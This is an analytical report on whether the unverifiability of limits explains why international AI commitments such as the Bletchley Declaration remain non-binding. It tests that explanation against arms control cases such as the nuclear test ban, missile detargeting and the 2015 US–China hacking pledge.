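# Declaratory AI commitments and whether unverifiability explains them

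## The claim and the terms it turns on

Declaratory commitments on artificial intelligence (AI) are public statements of intent or principle by governments or companies which create no legal obligation and no procedure for checking whether anyone keeps them. Since 2023 they have been the main instrument with which governments have responded, together, to the risks of advanced AI. The principal steps are these:

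- **2023, United States:** Washington issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and invited other states to endorse it.
- **November 2023, Bletchley Park:** 28 countries, China among them, and the European Union endorsed a declaration on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.
- **May 2024, Geneva:** American and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal talks on AI.
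- **May 2024, Seoul:** a second summit yielded another declaration by governments and a set of voluntary pledges by AI companies.
- **November 2024, Lima:** Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **September 2026, Washington:** the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

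None of the six is a treaty, and none assigns anyone to check whether the participants keep their commitments. This is puzzling because many of the same governments have written treaties about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, some of which provide for inspectors, and at Bletchley they warned that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The items on the list also differ in kind. The Geneva meeting produced no joint text. The Washington dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House wording quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), so it is a promise to talk and doesn't restrict either side's conduct. In diplomacy, a confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of military exercises, meant to reduce misunderstanding between rivals without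 limiting their forces. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the dialogue could serve as one, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

### Four premises

A common explanation is that AI diplomacy produced declarations rather than binding limits largely because governments thought they couldn't verify compliance with such limits. This report calls that the verification explanation.

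An agreement is *legally binding* if it creates an obligation under international law, whether or not anyone checks compliance. *Verification* is the process by which one party gains well-founded confidence that another is keeping an agreement, usually by being able to detect violations. *Monitoring* is the narrower task of collecting the information that verification relies on, either through a state's own intelligence or with the other side's cooperation.

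The explanation draws on mainstream research on international institutions, which *Information & International Agreements* (Koremenos and Raustiala, 2010) summarises. States that make an agreement often have a reason to break it later, and they are often unsure how burdensome it will be to keep. So they commit cautiously, and many agree only to what they were going to do anyway. An agreement's *depth* is how far it requires a party to depart from what it would have done without it. A shallow agreement needs little policing, because hardly any party will want to break it. In a deep agreement, each party fears that the others will cheat, so it wants accurate information about them before it signs. When that information is patchy or missing, cooperation tends to break down.

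In the case of AI, suppose two governments consider a compute threshold, which is a limit or reporting trigger based on the amount of computation used to train a model. A leading country would give up a lot under a strict limit, and a country that cheated would gain a lot, so each government would want to inspect the other's data centres. But enough access to prove compliance may also expose secrets that a rival can exploit, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. If the two governments can't find a form of checking that both will accept, they drop the limit and publish principles instead. They need not be cynical to do this, since both would have preferred a stronger agreement.

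Written out as premises, the explanation makes four claims:

1. The commitments are declaratory.
2. The parties wanted limits that would bind them.
3. They believed that nobody could verify such limits.
4. That belief, more than anything else, decided the form of what they signed.

Reading the texts is enough to test whether the commitments are declaratory. In the sense used here, a document is declaratory only if it creates no duty under international law and gives no body the right to demand evidence. A pledge with no legal force but with a working inspection procedure would therefore not be declaratory.

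The premise that the parties wanted binding limits is easy to overlook and much harder to establish, since governments rarely publish what they would have accepted. If they never wanted such limits, unverifiability does not explain why their commitments are only declaratory. A negotiating record in which no government whose consent mattered ever proposed a limit would count heavily against the premise. So would evidence that a government rejected a limit to keep its freedom to build, without ever asking how compliance would be checked.

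The verifiability explanation depends on what officials believed at the time. A mistaken belief that a limit was unverifiable would explain their conduct as well as a correct one, and a monitoring scheme that no negotiator had heard of could not have influenced them. Official assessments from the time that a limit was checkable would refute the premise, as would good evidence that the question never came up. The belief must also concern a particular limit, because "AI is unverifiable" is too broad to test. Koremenos and Raustiala cite Ronald Mitchell's point that a flat ban is easier to monitor than a complicated regulatory scheme, and that a ballistic missile test is obvious while dumping at sea is easily concealed. Similarly, a government might think it could detect an enormous training run but not a change to a model's software.

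The causal claim can be false even if the other three are true. A government may want a limit, think it impossible to check, and sign a declaration because its legislature would never have ratified any treaty. Evidence against the claim would come from cases where governments chose declarations although checking was easy, or accepted legal obligations although checking was impossible. The history of arms control includes both.

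### Legality, structure and substance

Before turning to that history it helps to separate two verbs, *bind* and *verify*, that slide into each other in ordinary talk. People call a treaty toothless if it has no legal force, if it has no inspectors, or if it asks for nothing much. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, pulled these complaints apart. Kal Raustiala, a scholar of international law, describes agreements along three dimensions:

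- *Legality* is whether the agreement is legally binding. Raustiala calls a binding agreement a contract and a non-binding one a pledge.
- *Structure* is the set of provisions for monitoring what the parties do and for responding when they fail to comply. It runs from no review at all to inspections, courts and sanctions.
- *Substance* is what the agreement asks of its parties, and above all its depth.

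Structure and substance vary by degree, but Raustiala holds that legality does not. He cites Hume, via the lawyer Jan Klabbers, for the point that half-rights and half-obligations seem natural in daily life but are absurd in law. There are borderline cases, such as the International Court of Justice's ruling that an exchange of notes among Gulf states amounted to a treaty between Qatar and Bahrain. Raustiala considers such cases highly unusual and no guide to most agreements.

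Raustiala therefore objects to the phrase "soft law". Some writers use it for texts without legal force, such as the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states from both Cold War blocs and neutral Europe set out principles for their relations. Others use it for vague, hortatory wording in a binding treaty. The jurist R. R. Baxter used it for commitments that nobody could enforce. So calling an agreement "soft" can mean that it lacks legality, substance or structure, and a reader cannot tell which. Raustiala adds that many constitutional rules are unlikely to be enforced by a court, yet nobody calls a constitution soft law for that reason.

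According to the verification explanation, a gap in structure (no workable checking) caused a gap in legality (no binding obligation). If a single word covers both gaps, this claim is true by definition and there is nothing left to investigate.

Others put less weight than Raustiala does on whether an agreement is legally binding. He cites Steven Ratner's suggestion that many government officials are unaware of the difference between hard and soft law and often do not care about it. Guzman and Meyer report in *International Soft Law* that scholars disagree about why states use soft law, and even about whether it is a coherent category. Guzman goes further in his other work. As Raustiala (2008) describes his view in *Raustiala on How International Law Works*, making an agreement legally binding is like writing it on special red paper that everybody understands to mean the promise is very serious.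 On this view, states can also show seriousness by adjusting other features of the treaty or by staking their reputation outside it, and the total is what counts. Raustiala concedes that this is right "to some degree".

Guzman's position suggests a rival explanation. Features of agreements tend to occur together. In *Why Isn't There More Soft Law?* (2008), a reply to Raustiala on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, he observes that soft-law agreements almost never include procedures for resolving disputes. If states first decide how much they want to commit, and then choose legal form and review procedures to match, a document may lack both legal force and verification because its signatories wanted little commitment. Neither absence would then explain the other.

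### Four combinations

Setting depth aside for a moment, legality and verification give four possible combinations. States have used all of them.

| | Verified | Unverified |
|---|---|---|
| **Legally binding** | New START (2010) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972); Moscow Treaty (2002) |
| **Not legally binding** | Iran nuclear deal (2015); Stockholm Document (1986) | Bletchley Declaration (2023) |

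*New START* was a treaty between the United States and Russia that capped each side's deployed strategic nuclear warheads at 1,550. The parties exchanged data on their forces and each could carry out up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Wan, Tefera and colleagues record in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that inspections stopped with the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, that Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and that the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

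The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits its parties from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. An attempt to add a verification protocol failed in 2001 when, in the words of Wan and colleagues, "major powers" blocked it. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and joined it, then ran a large secret weapons programme.

The Moscow Treaty required the United States and Russia to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. It contained no verification provisions of its own. Raustiala quotes the White House fact sheet, which in one sentence described the treaty as legally binding and as codifying reductions the two presidents had already announced.

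The *Iran nuclear deal* limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The parties framed their commitments as political, and the Obama administration told Congress that the deal was not a treaty. But inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) closely monitored Iran's declared nuclear sites. When the United States left the deal in 2018, the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying with the limits.

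The *Stockholm Document* came out of the diplomatic process that the Helsinki Final Act had begun. Its 35 participating states agreed to give notice of large military exercises and to admit inspectors at short notice, with no right of refusal. The Soviet Union thus accepted on-site inspection on its own territory. The document describes its measures as politically binding, which in diplomacy means they are not legally binding.

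The signatories of the *Bletchley Declaration* recorded shared concerns about frontier AI and agreed to keep meeting. The declaration has no legal force and no procedure for checking compliance.

Some of these placements are rough. Part of the IAEA's access in Iran rested on a binding safeguards agreement, and the United Nations Security Council had endorsed the deal in a resolution, so the case is not purely non-binding. "Unverified" describes what a text provides for, and the parties may be able to find out more than that. The Moscow Treaty provided for no inspections, but inspections under an older treaty, START I, continued until 2009, and both countries had satellites. Koremenos and Raustiala note that such *national technical means*, a state's own methods of watching another, mostly need no permission and go unmentioned in treaty texts.

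Even so, the table shows that lack of verification does not by itself explain lack of legal force. Governments bound themselves in law not to make biological weapons although they had no way to check on one another. They also admitted inspectors under the Stockholm and Iran documents, which were not legally binding. Dinah Shelton, whom Raustiala cites, suggests that states may accept closer scrutiny under a non-binding text because it is non-binding. If so, declaratory form and verification are not inherently at odds, and a government that wanted checks on AI without a treaty had precedents to work from.

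A defender of the verification explanation can reply that it needs only one more step to cover AI. Guzman's *The Design of International Agreements* argues that features that make a promise credible improve compliance but increase the harm when a party violates the agreement anyway. Suppose that two rivals cannot see each other's violations equally well. One has a free press, independent courts and employees who talk, and expects its own breaches to come out. The other does not. A binding treaty would then constrain only the open country, which has good reason to refuse legal form until it can check its rival's compliance. This seems to be the best account of how unverifiability could lead governments to reject binding commitments. It is a hypothesis about what governments thought, however, and the same asymmetry did not stop the United States from joining the Biological Weapons Convention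 with the Soviet Union.

A good part of the reason is depth, which the table leaves out. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so the treaty required little of the United States that it had not already decided to do. The Moscow Treaty likewise recorded cuts that both presidents had already announced. In each case, a government could accept a treaty without verification because it was giving up little. The ban on biological weapons was deep for the Soviet Union, which broke it.

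Two treaties are weak evidence for a general rule, but they fit the theory that Koremenos and Raustiala describe, in which fear of cheating pushes states towards shallow terms. That theory does not require shallow terms to be non-binding. Unverifiability could therefore explain why there are no deep limits on AI, but not why governments did not sign a shallow treaty. They could have made the Bletchley principles, or the Lima statement on nuclear decisions, binding without inspecting anything.

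A shallow agreement can still be useful. Raustiala holds that an agreement which merely ratifies the status quo has no effect on conduct, but he allows that some agreements are meant to prevent later backsliding, and gives the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example. A government that renounces something it has no present wish to do may find ten years later that keeping the promise means giving up something it now wants.

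The non-binding form of the AI texts also looks more unusual when compared with arms control. Raustiala found in 2005 that non-binding arms control instruments were concentrated in export controls. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention are binding, while the arrangements supplier countries use to coordinate nuclear exports, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, are not. If negotiators had treated frontier AI as they treated weapons, the usual result would have been a treaty, quite possibly a weak one with no inspectors.

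### How many agreements go unchecked

Six cases chosen by hand show that a combination is possible. They cannot show how common it is. Wan and colleagues attempted a count, using a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University. They sorted 128 arms control agreements, dating from 1817 to 2021, into four levels of oversight:

- *Verified compliance:* an independent body has rights of access and can confirm what states say about themselves.
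- *Demonstrated compliance:* states report on their own conduct and nobody verifies the reports.
- *Consultation:* parties can raise concerns, with no binding mechanism to resolve them.
- *No oversight:* the agreement provides for none of these things.

The last group is the largest, with nearly 40% of the agreements. Since the group with independent verification is smaller, more than 60% of the agreements lack it. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

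If those figures are even roughly right, unverified agreements are a normal product of arms diplomacy, and the binding ones are more than two odd exceptions. That weakens any argument that states could not have had a treaty because they could not check compliance. The clustering in the 1990s bears on what "unverifiable" means. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification is possible and depends on a political condition, "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". On that reading, an official who called limits on AI unverifiable in 2023 might have been describing relations between Washington and Beijing as much as any property of computers. The explanation is not entirely consistent, though, because the same analysis also says that the most durable regimes arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way of knowing about it, which sounds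 more like fear than trust.

The numbers need careful handling because they come from a two-day research sprint in April 2026, in which about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students worked with the data. The coding seems hasty. Wan and colleagues define verified compliance by the presence of an independent body, but they count New START, under which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases without one. They also list the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s among the achievements of independent inspection, although the resulting agreements relied on national technical means and had no on-site inspection. The 40% refers to "regulated weapons" in one heading but to agreements in the text. They use "treaties" and "agreements" interchangeably and do not separate binding texts from non-binding ones, so their count cannot be used to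 fill in the four cells of the table above.

The 40% figure also doesn't show how often agreements lack oversight because compliance couldn't be verified, since it groups together agreements that may lack it for different reasons. Wan and colleagues call the lack of oversight a political choice, and sometimes that choice may have been sensible. A nineteenth-century limit on warships, for example, hardly needed inspectors when anyone with a telescope could count the ships in harbour. Other agreements may have gone without oversight because nobody was able to check compliance, or because the parties had promised too little to be worth checking.

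## When a promise works without being checked

An agreement may have no inspectors because checking compliance is impossible or because it is unnecessary, and the phrase "needs no verification" can mean either. Nobody can check a promise not to think about attacking a neighbour. A promise to drive on the left is easy to check, but a country hardly needs to, because drivers who break it endanger themselves. Such a promise is *self-enforcing*, meaning that each party does better by keeping it, provided the others keep it too.

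The two meanings point to different motives for choosing a declaration. One government may settle for a declaration because it wanted a limit on its rival but could not check compliance. Another may prefer one because it expects everyone to keep the promise anyway, so inspections would only add expense and expose secrets. When monitoring improves, the first government should seek the limit it originally wanted, while the second has no reason to. More cynically, a government might sign a promise that is both uncheckable and tempting to break because it wants the credit for signing.

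The verification explanation needs the second-best motive, so it helps to know when a promise that nobody inspects would hold.

### The arming state and the monitoring state

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use a mathematical model to study when arms control promises work without being checked. Arming is expensive, and two rivals could in principle save that expense by negotiating the outcome that an arms race would produce. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side inspect.

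Their model has an arming state, which might build weapons, and a monitoring state, which worries that it will. The two are in dispute over something they could divide between them, and they play the same round again and again:

1. The monitoring state either takes a costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or it offers a peaceful settlement for that round. A costly action ends the game.
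2. The arming state chooses whether to be *open* to monitoring, for example by admitting inspectors, or *closed*. It then accepts or rejects the offer, and a rejection leads to conflict.
3. If it accepts, it decides in secret whether to invest in arms. The investment costs money and may fail.
4. If the investment succeeds, everybody learns of it at once. If it fails, the monitoring state may still detect the attempt, and is more likely to do so if the arming state is open.

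In an arms control deal, the arming state agrees not to invest and the monitoring state rewards it with better offers. If either side catches the other breaking the deal, both go back to behaving as they would have without one. Coe and Vaynman call a deal without inspections a *closed deal*. The monitoring state has to rely on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. They prove that such a deal can exist if and only if

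δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

where:

- **δ** (delta) is the weight a state puts on the next round compared with the present one, between 0 and 1.
- **λ** (lambda) is the chance that one round of investment succeeds.
- **τ** (tau) is the chance that the monitoring state's own intelligence detects an investment that has not yet succeeded.
- **S** is the surplus, or what the two sides together gain from having the deal.
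- **k** is the cost of one round of investment.
- **G** is how much better off the arming state is after arming successfully than after being caught and punished.

The right side of the inequality is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from a round of investment minus its cost. The left side is the most that cheating could put at risk. The monitoring state cannot offer a reward larger than S, because it would then prefer to abandon the deal. It can withdraw the reward only if it discovers the cheating, which happens if the investment succeeds (probability λ), or if the investment fails and intelligence detects it (probability τ(1 − λ)).

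Suppose δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1 and S = 2. The left side then works out at 0.36 + 1.44τ, and whether the deal holds depends on G:

| Gain from successful cheating (G) | Temptation to cheat (right side) | Left side if τ = 0 | Detection needed per round (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.01 | 0.36 | none |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 | none |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.36 | about 0.31 |

With G = 5, intelligence has to supply the missing 0.44, and 0.44 divided by 1.44 is about 0.31. If the monitoring state's spies and satellites would catch fewer than three attempts in ten, there is no closed deal. (The numbers are invented. They also treat S and G as independent, whereas in the full model both depend on what the two states would do without a deal.)

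The deals with G = 0.5 and G = 2 both survive without any detection, but for different reasons. At G = 0.5, the state would not arm even without a deal, because the gain wouldn't cover the expense of arming. The promise is shallow, and Coe and Vaynman set such cases aside because they require no deal. At G = 2, the state would arm if there were no deal. It keeps its promise because successful arming would become known and the state would lose the rewards. An unmonitored promise can therefore change what a government does, but only if the temptation is modest and the deal is worth keeping.

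In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm. The same surplus must then outweigh both states' temptation to cheat. If both states have the numbers above and S stays at 2, the deal with G = 2 no longer holds without monitoring, and each side must detect cheating about 11% of the time. With G = 5, the required rate rises from 31% to 86%. Unmonitored promises therefore hold under much narrower conditions when both rivals can arm.

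Coe and Vaynman assume that successful arming becomes public immediately, because a newly armed state wants to show its strength in order to bargain with it. That is reasonable for a battleship, but less so for software, such as a way into a rival's computer networks, which the rival can close once it knows about it, or an AI model that a government uses quietly. If success stays hidden, the cheater keeps both its new capability and the rewards of the deal, and only detection can deter it. In the example, all of the 0.36 on the left side came from the automatic discovery of success, so without that discovery and without detection the left side is zero and the deal with G = 2 collapses. A secret capability is worth less in negotiations, which reduces the temptation to cheat somewhat, but if any temptation remains, nothing deters the state from breaking its promise.

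### Why states refuse inspectors

Suppose intelligence would detect cheating 15% of the time and the deal needs 31%. The arming state could make up the difference by opening itself to inspection. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum level of detection the *transparency requirement*. Openness also has an upper limit, because inspectors may learn where a base is weak or how many permitted missiles a factory makes. Under the *security requirement*, the monitoring state must not learn so much that it would rather attack or outbuild its rival than keep the deal. When this transparency–security trade-off is severe, any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side is too dangerous for the other, and no deal is possible.

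Without the trade-off, the model always allows a deal, however large the temptation to cheat, because perfect monitoring would expose a cheater at once and leave the monitoring state no worse off than if it had never signed. In Coe and Vaynman's account, then, states could usually verify a limit, but doing so would reveal secrets that one of them won't give up. Limits that are unverifiable in the strict sense are rare.

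How much inspection an agreement needs depends on what it restricts. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, so a ban on producing fissile material needs inspectors at a limited number of sites. Turning that material into a bomb is quick, small-scale work that could happen at many military bases, so a ban on it would need inspectors at all of them. Capabilities that also have civilian versions are even harder to monitor. Coe and Vaynman say rivals would struggle to limit cyber weapons from the outside but could limit warships that way. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the trade-off to AI data centres.

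Coe and Vaynman looked for the same pattern in history. States that faced intrusive inspections, they found, usually made no deal or limited only what each could watch for itself:

- **Between the world wars**, the naval powers capped large warships without any inspections, because the ships took years to build in open yards where spies and journalists could see them. They made no agreement on aircraft or armies. Britain resisted inspections partly because its stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level" and it did not want France to find out.
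- **In Iraq**, Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction concerned his palaces and the security office that both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded his life. American intelligence had already penetrated earlier inspection teams. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.
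- **During the Cold War**, a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964 because neither superpower would accept the inspections it required. Satellites later made the SALT I agreement possible, and the negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles because launchers were what satellites could see.

The exceptions fit the theory too. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty included intrusive inspections, but only after the United States had dropped its demand to inspect any site at any time. American negotiators proposed access to a single missile factory, and a sensor that would detect a banned missile without revealing details of the other missiles made there.

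This is strong evidence that officials worried about the trade-off, but weaker evidence of how often it decided the outcome, because Coe and Vaynman chose their cases. The arms races they cover account for almost 40% of world military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Their appendix also complicates the account of the 1964 freeze, because Moscow objected that a freeze would lock in its inferior numbers. Washington sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, because it expected the Soviets to refuse and wanted the moral high ground. So a government that insists on verification may not want a limit at all.

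Coe and Vaynman's theory has three possible outcomes: a deal with inspections, a deal that each side monitors from outside, or no deal. It does not include a declaration in place of a limit. In the model, a promise that is tempting to break and that nobody can check does not change anyone's behavior, so the states have no deal whether or not they publish a text. The theory can explain why rivals leave something unlimited, but it does not address why they then issue a statement about it.

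### The 1963 test ban and the moratorium before it

The nuclear test ban shows how governments can respond to a verification problem without giving up on a legally binding agreement. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) traces the negotiations. In 1958 an international conference of experts concluded that a network of monitoring stations, with inspections if needed, could police a ban on all nuclear tests. The talks then stalled over inspections, because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake and Moscow regarded foreign inspectors as spies. By early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. As Daley points out, neither number came from a technical expert, and each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government would accept.

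In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and proposed a ban that left out underground tests. When the American negotiator Averell Harriman reached Moscow, Khrushchev compared American assurances about inspection to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room but not the bacon. Ten days later they had a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It needed no control posts and no international body, as Kennedy said in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, his television address on 26 July.

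Kennedy (1963), in *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, explained that the treaty "prohibits only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police". His argument resembles Coe and Vaynman's inequality. He wrote that any test big enough to matter would run a substantial risk of detection, and that this risk outweighed the potential gains. Even undetected tests, he argued, could not give an enemy enough new strength to survive American retaliation.

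The three governments had found that one part of their problem could not be checked on terms they would accept, so they dropped that part and made legally binding commitments on the rest. According to the verification explanation, governments handled AI differently, keeping the broad subject and dropping the legal obligation.

Underground tests were left out partly because nobody could check them and partly because they were the tests the American military most wanted to keep. According to Kimball and Boese, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave their support in return for a promise of "comprehensive and aggressive underground testing".

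Before the treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain made a commitment more like an AI declaration. From late 1958 they stopped testing both above and below ground for nearly three years, with no treaty in force. A document in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* file calls their statements "exchanges of intentions". So governments have used a voluntary promise to restrict activities when they could not agree how to verify a treaty covering them. The moratorium ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing after long preparation. American laboratories had also stayed ready to test, and the United States resumed underground tests about two weeks later. The Soviet Union announced its decision openly, so better seismometers would not have saved the moratorium, though inspectors with wide access might have noticed the preparations.

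### Missiles aimed at nothing

On 14 January 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that their countries would stop aiming strategic nuclear missiles at each other by the end of May. This step, known as detargeting, changed the settings in the weapons' computers but did not move the weapons. According to the White House (1994), three types of American missile would hold no targeting information. The older Minuteman III needed a target to keep its guidance system aligned, so it would be aimed at the ocean. The White House had only Russia's assurance that Russian measures were "comparable".

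Almost nobody claimed that either side could check the other's promise. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that specialists saw virtually no way to do so, because top-secret computer programs controlled the missiles. Vladimir Kozin, an official in the Russian foreign ministry's arms control department, was more hopeful. In The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets*, he described tamper-proof electronic tags that each side could fit to its missiles' computers and the other could read by satellite, though he admitted they would hardly work on a submerged submarine.

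A government that secretly left its missiles aimed would have gained almost no advantage over one that kept its word, because anyone planning an attack could restore the targets first. The Federation of American Scientists put the time needed to re-aim the missiles at seconds to minutes. Feiveson (2000), in *How to lengthen the nuclear fuse*, called the pact "symbolic only" because the missiles kept their wartime targets in computer memory. Felgenhauer, in *Strategic detargeting a very small comfort*, thought the Russians probably had very little to change, because their missiles seemed to receive targets along with the order to launch.

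Detargeting was therefore both impossible to check and not worth cheating on, and the second fact explains its form better than the first. If the two presidents had wanted a deeper measure, they could have taken warheads off missiles, which inspectors could at least have seen. Yeltsin seemed to offer that in Paris in May 1997, but his aides quickly explained that he had only meant to stop aiming missiles at NATO countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997). The Russian government chose the shallower measure even though the deeper one would have been easier to verify.

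Defenders of the pledge claimed one practical benefit, that a missile launched by accident would no longer hit its old target. Since neither government wanted to start a war by accident, each would have its own reason to carry out the pledge. But Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, argued that a Russian missile launched by accident would automatically revert to its previous target. If he was right, Russia's pledge gave Americans little protection, and they had no way to find out. Unverifiability mattered here even though neither side was tempted to cheat, because the value of the promise depended on how the missiles' targeting systems worked.

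The pledge also had a political use at home. By Representative Curt Weldon's count in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), Clinton had assured Americans at least 130 times by June 1997 that Russian missiles no longer threatened them. Weldon cited testimony by Blair that Russia could re-aim a missile in ten seconds, and a Defense Department report that nobody could verify the pledge. He complained that the president was lulling the public into accepting smaller defence budgets. Weldon had an interest in raising the alarm, because he wanted more money for missile defence. But his Democratic opponent in the debate, Ron Dellums, disagreed mainly about the wording of Weldon's amendment and conceded that they were "talking about trying to verify some things we cannot verify". Even if a promise requires no sacrifice from a government abroad,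 it can mislead voters at home if a president presents it as an established fact.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

The American and Chinese pledge on commercial hacking differs from detargeting because breaking it could be very profitable and outsiders had a fair chance of seeing at least some violations.

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The pledge did not cover spying on governments and armies. The two sides agreed to hold regular ministerial meetings on cybercrime and to set up a hotline, but they signed no treaty and appointed no inspectors. Anyone judging compliance had to establish who stole a file and why. The motive was difficult to establish because the design of a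 jet engine interests both air forces and airliner manufacturers.

Private security companies had been watching Chinese hackers for years because their customers were the victims. Within a month, CrowdStrike reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had kept trying to break into technology and drug companies, beginning the day after the announcement. In June 2016 another firm, FireEye, reported on 72 groups that it believed were working from China or in support of Chinese interests. It found that they had compromised around 60 networks a month in early 2013 but fewer than ten in May 2016.

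The pledge cannot have started the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents spoke. FireEye pointed to several other causes. American prosecutors had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking in May 2014, and in the summer of 2015 the Obama administration was openly considering sanctions. Xi was also centralising control of the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which would have reined in officers who hacked for private profit. The pledge may have consolidated a change that these pressures had produced. It may also have resulted from them, since Beijing agreed to it when sanctions seemed close.

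The data also have the hidden-success problem, because FireEye could only count break-ins that somebody had noticed. The count would fall whether hackers stopped or learned to hide better, and FireEye described the remaining operations as fewer but more focused.

The restraint, if that is what it was, did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with stealing business secrets from companies around the world in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations. By then the two countries were also in a trade war. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the surplus had plausibly shrunk, meaning China had less goodwill to protect by keeping the pledge.

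The 2015 pledge is therefore weak evidence that a declaration alone can restrain a tempted rival. It is better evidence that a declaration can work for a time when the other side can see some violations and has a punishment ready. Neither the monitoring nor the punishment was in the pledge's text.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. Critics argue that unverified declarations between rivals are cheap talk, because a government that intends to cheat will sign as readily as an honest one, so a signature doesn't show whether a government will comply.

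The game theorist Robert Aumann showed that an unchecked promise can fail to reassure even when both sides would prefer to cooperate. Suppose that each of two states would disarm if it were sure the other would, but that each also benefits from the other's disarmament whether or not it disarms itself. A nervous state that intends to keep its weapons still wants its rival to believe its promise to disarm. The rival knows this, so the promise gives it no reason to be reassured. Promises are more useful when the speaker would want to be believed only if it was telling the truth, as when two drivers agree which side of the road to use.

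The simplest answer to the charge is that declarations work as *signals*. Leaders who make a promise in front of allies and voters usually risk their reputation by breaking it, and they will hesitate to make one they plan to break. But reputation suffers only if somebody finds out, so a promise that nobody can check is a poor signal for the same reason that it is a poor limit. Clinton gave his word on detargeting more than a hundred times, yet no ordinary event could have shown that the missiles were still aimed. Hacking that broke Xi's promise, by contrast, left evidence on victims' networks, and officials could embarrass him with it.

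Guzman expects breaking a more credible promise to do more harm, so states might also accept a weak signal when a stronger one is available. A company that breaches a contract usually pays damages to the other party, but a state that breaches an agreement loses reputation, and that loss brings the other state little or no benefit. Parties that think a breach is fairly likely may therefore leave out monitoring and legal form even when they could check compliance. A declaration chosen for this reason would look the same as one chosen because checking was impossible.

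Declarations can also create shared expectations about what counts as misconduct. Before 2015 the Chinese government had not accepted the American distinction between spying for national security and stealing for commercial advantage. Both presidents stated that distinction in the pledge, and the leaders of the G20 group of major economies adopted similar language two months later. When Joyce accused China in 2018, he could point to its own promise. A pledge can be used this way without being verified, although an accuser still needs evidence to persuade anyone.

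The remaining defence is that such promises build confidence. Clinton's press secretary described Yeltsin's 1997 announcement as confidence-building, according to the Minnesota Daily's *Yeltsin promises detarget nuclear missiles*. Misunderstanding is one reason rivals arm or keep their forces on hair-trigger alert, and Kozin thought that detargeting would relieve a "constant psychological pressure" on both sides. But the officers who might have doubted Russian intentions in 1994 could not see whether Russia had detargeted its missiles, and those who believed it had were mostly people who already trusted Moscow. The Stockholm Document gave sceptics evidence to examine, through its advance notices and its right to send inspectors. A statement about who or what controls a nuclear launch, such as the one Biden and Xi made in Lima, gives them much less evidence.

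## What the Bletchley and Seoul documents commit anyone to

Nobody can break a clause of an AI declaration unless it is reasonably clear who must do what, by when, and what evidence would show that they had failed. A *limit* must also rule out something that a government or company could otherwise do. If a declaration contains no limits, its signatories had no limits to verify, so unverifiability can't be what kept it from being binding.

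### Affirming and resolving at Bletchley

In the UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories affirm or reaffirm something six times, resolve to do something four times and encourage others to do something once, but they never use the verb "commit".

Most of the affirmations are opinions. The governments affirm that AI should be safe and human-centric, that understanding its risks is urgent, and that companies building unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. A government could hardly breach these affirmations except by saying it no longer agreed with them.

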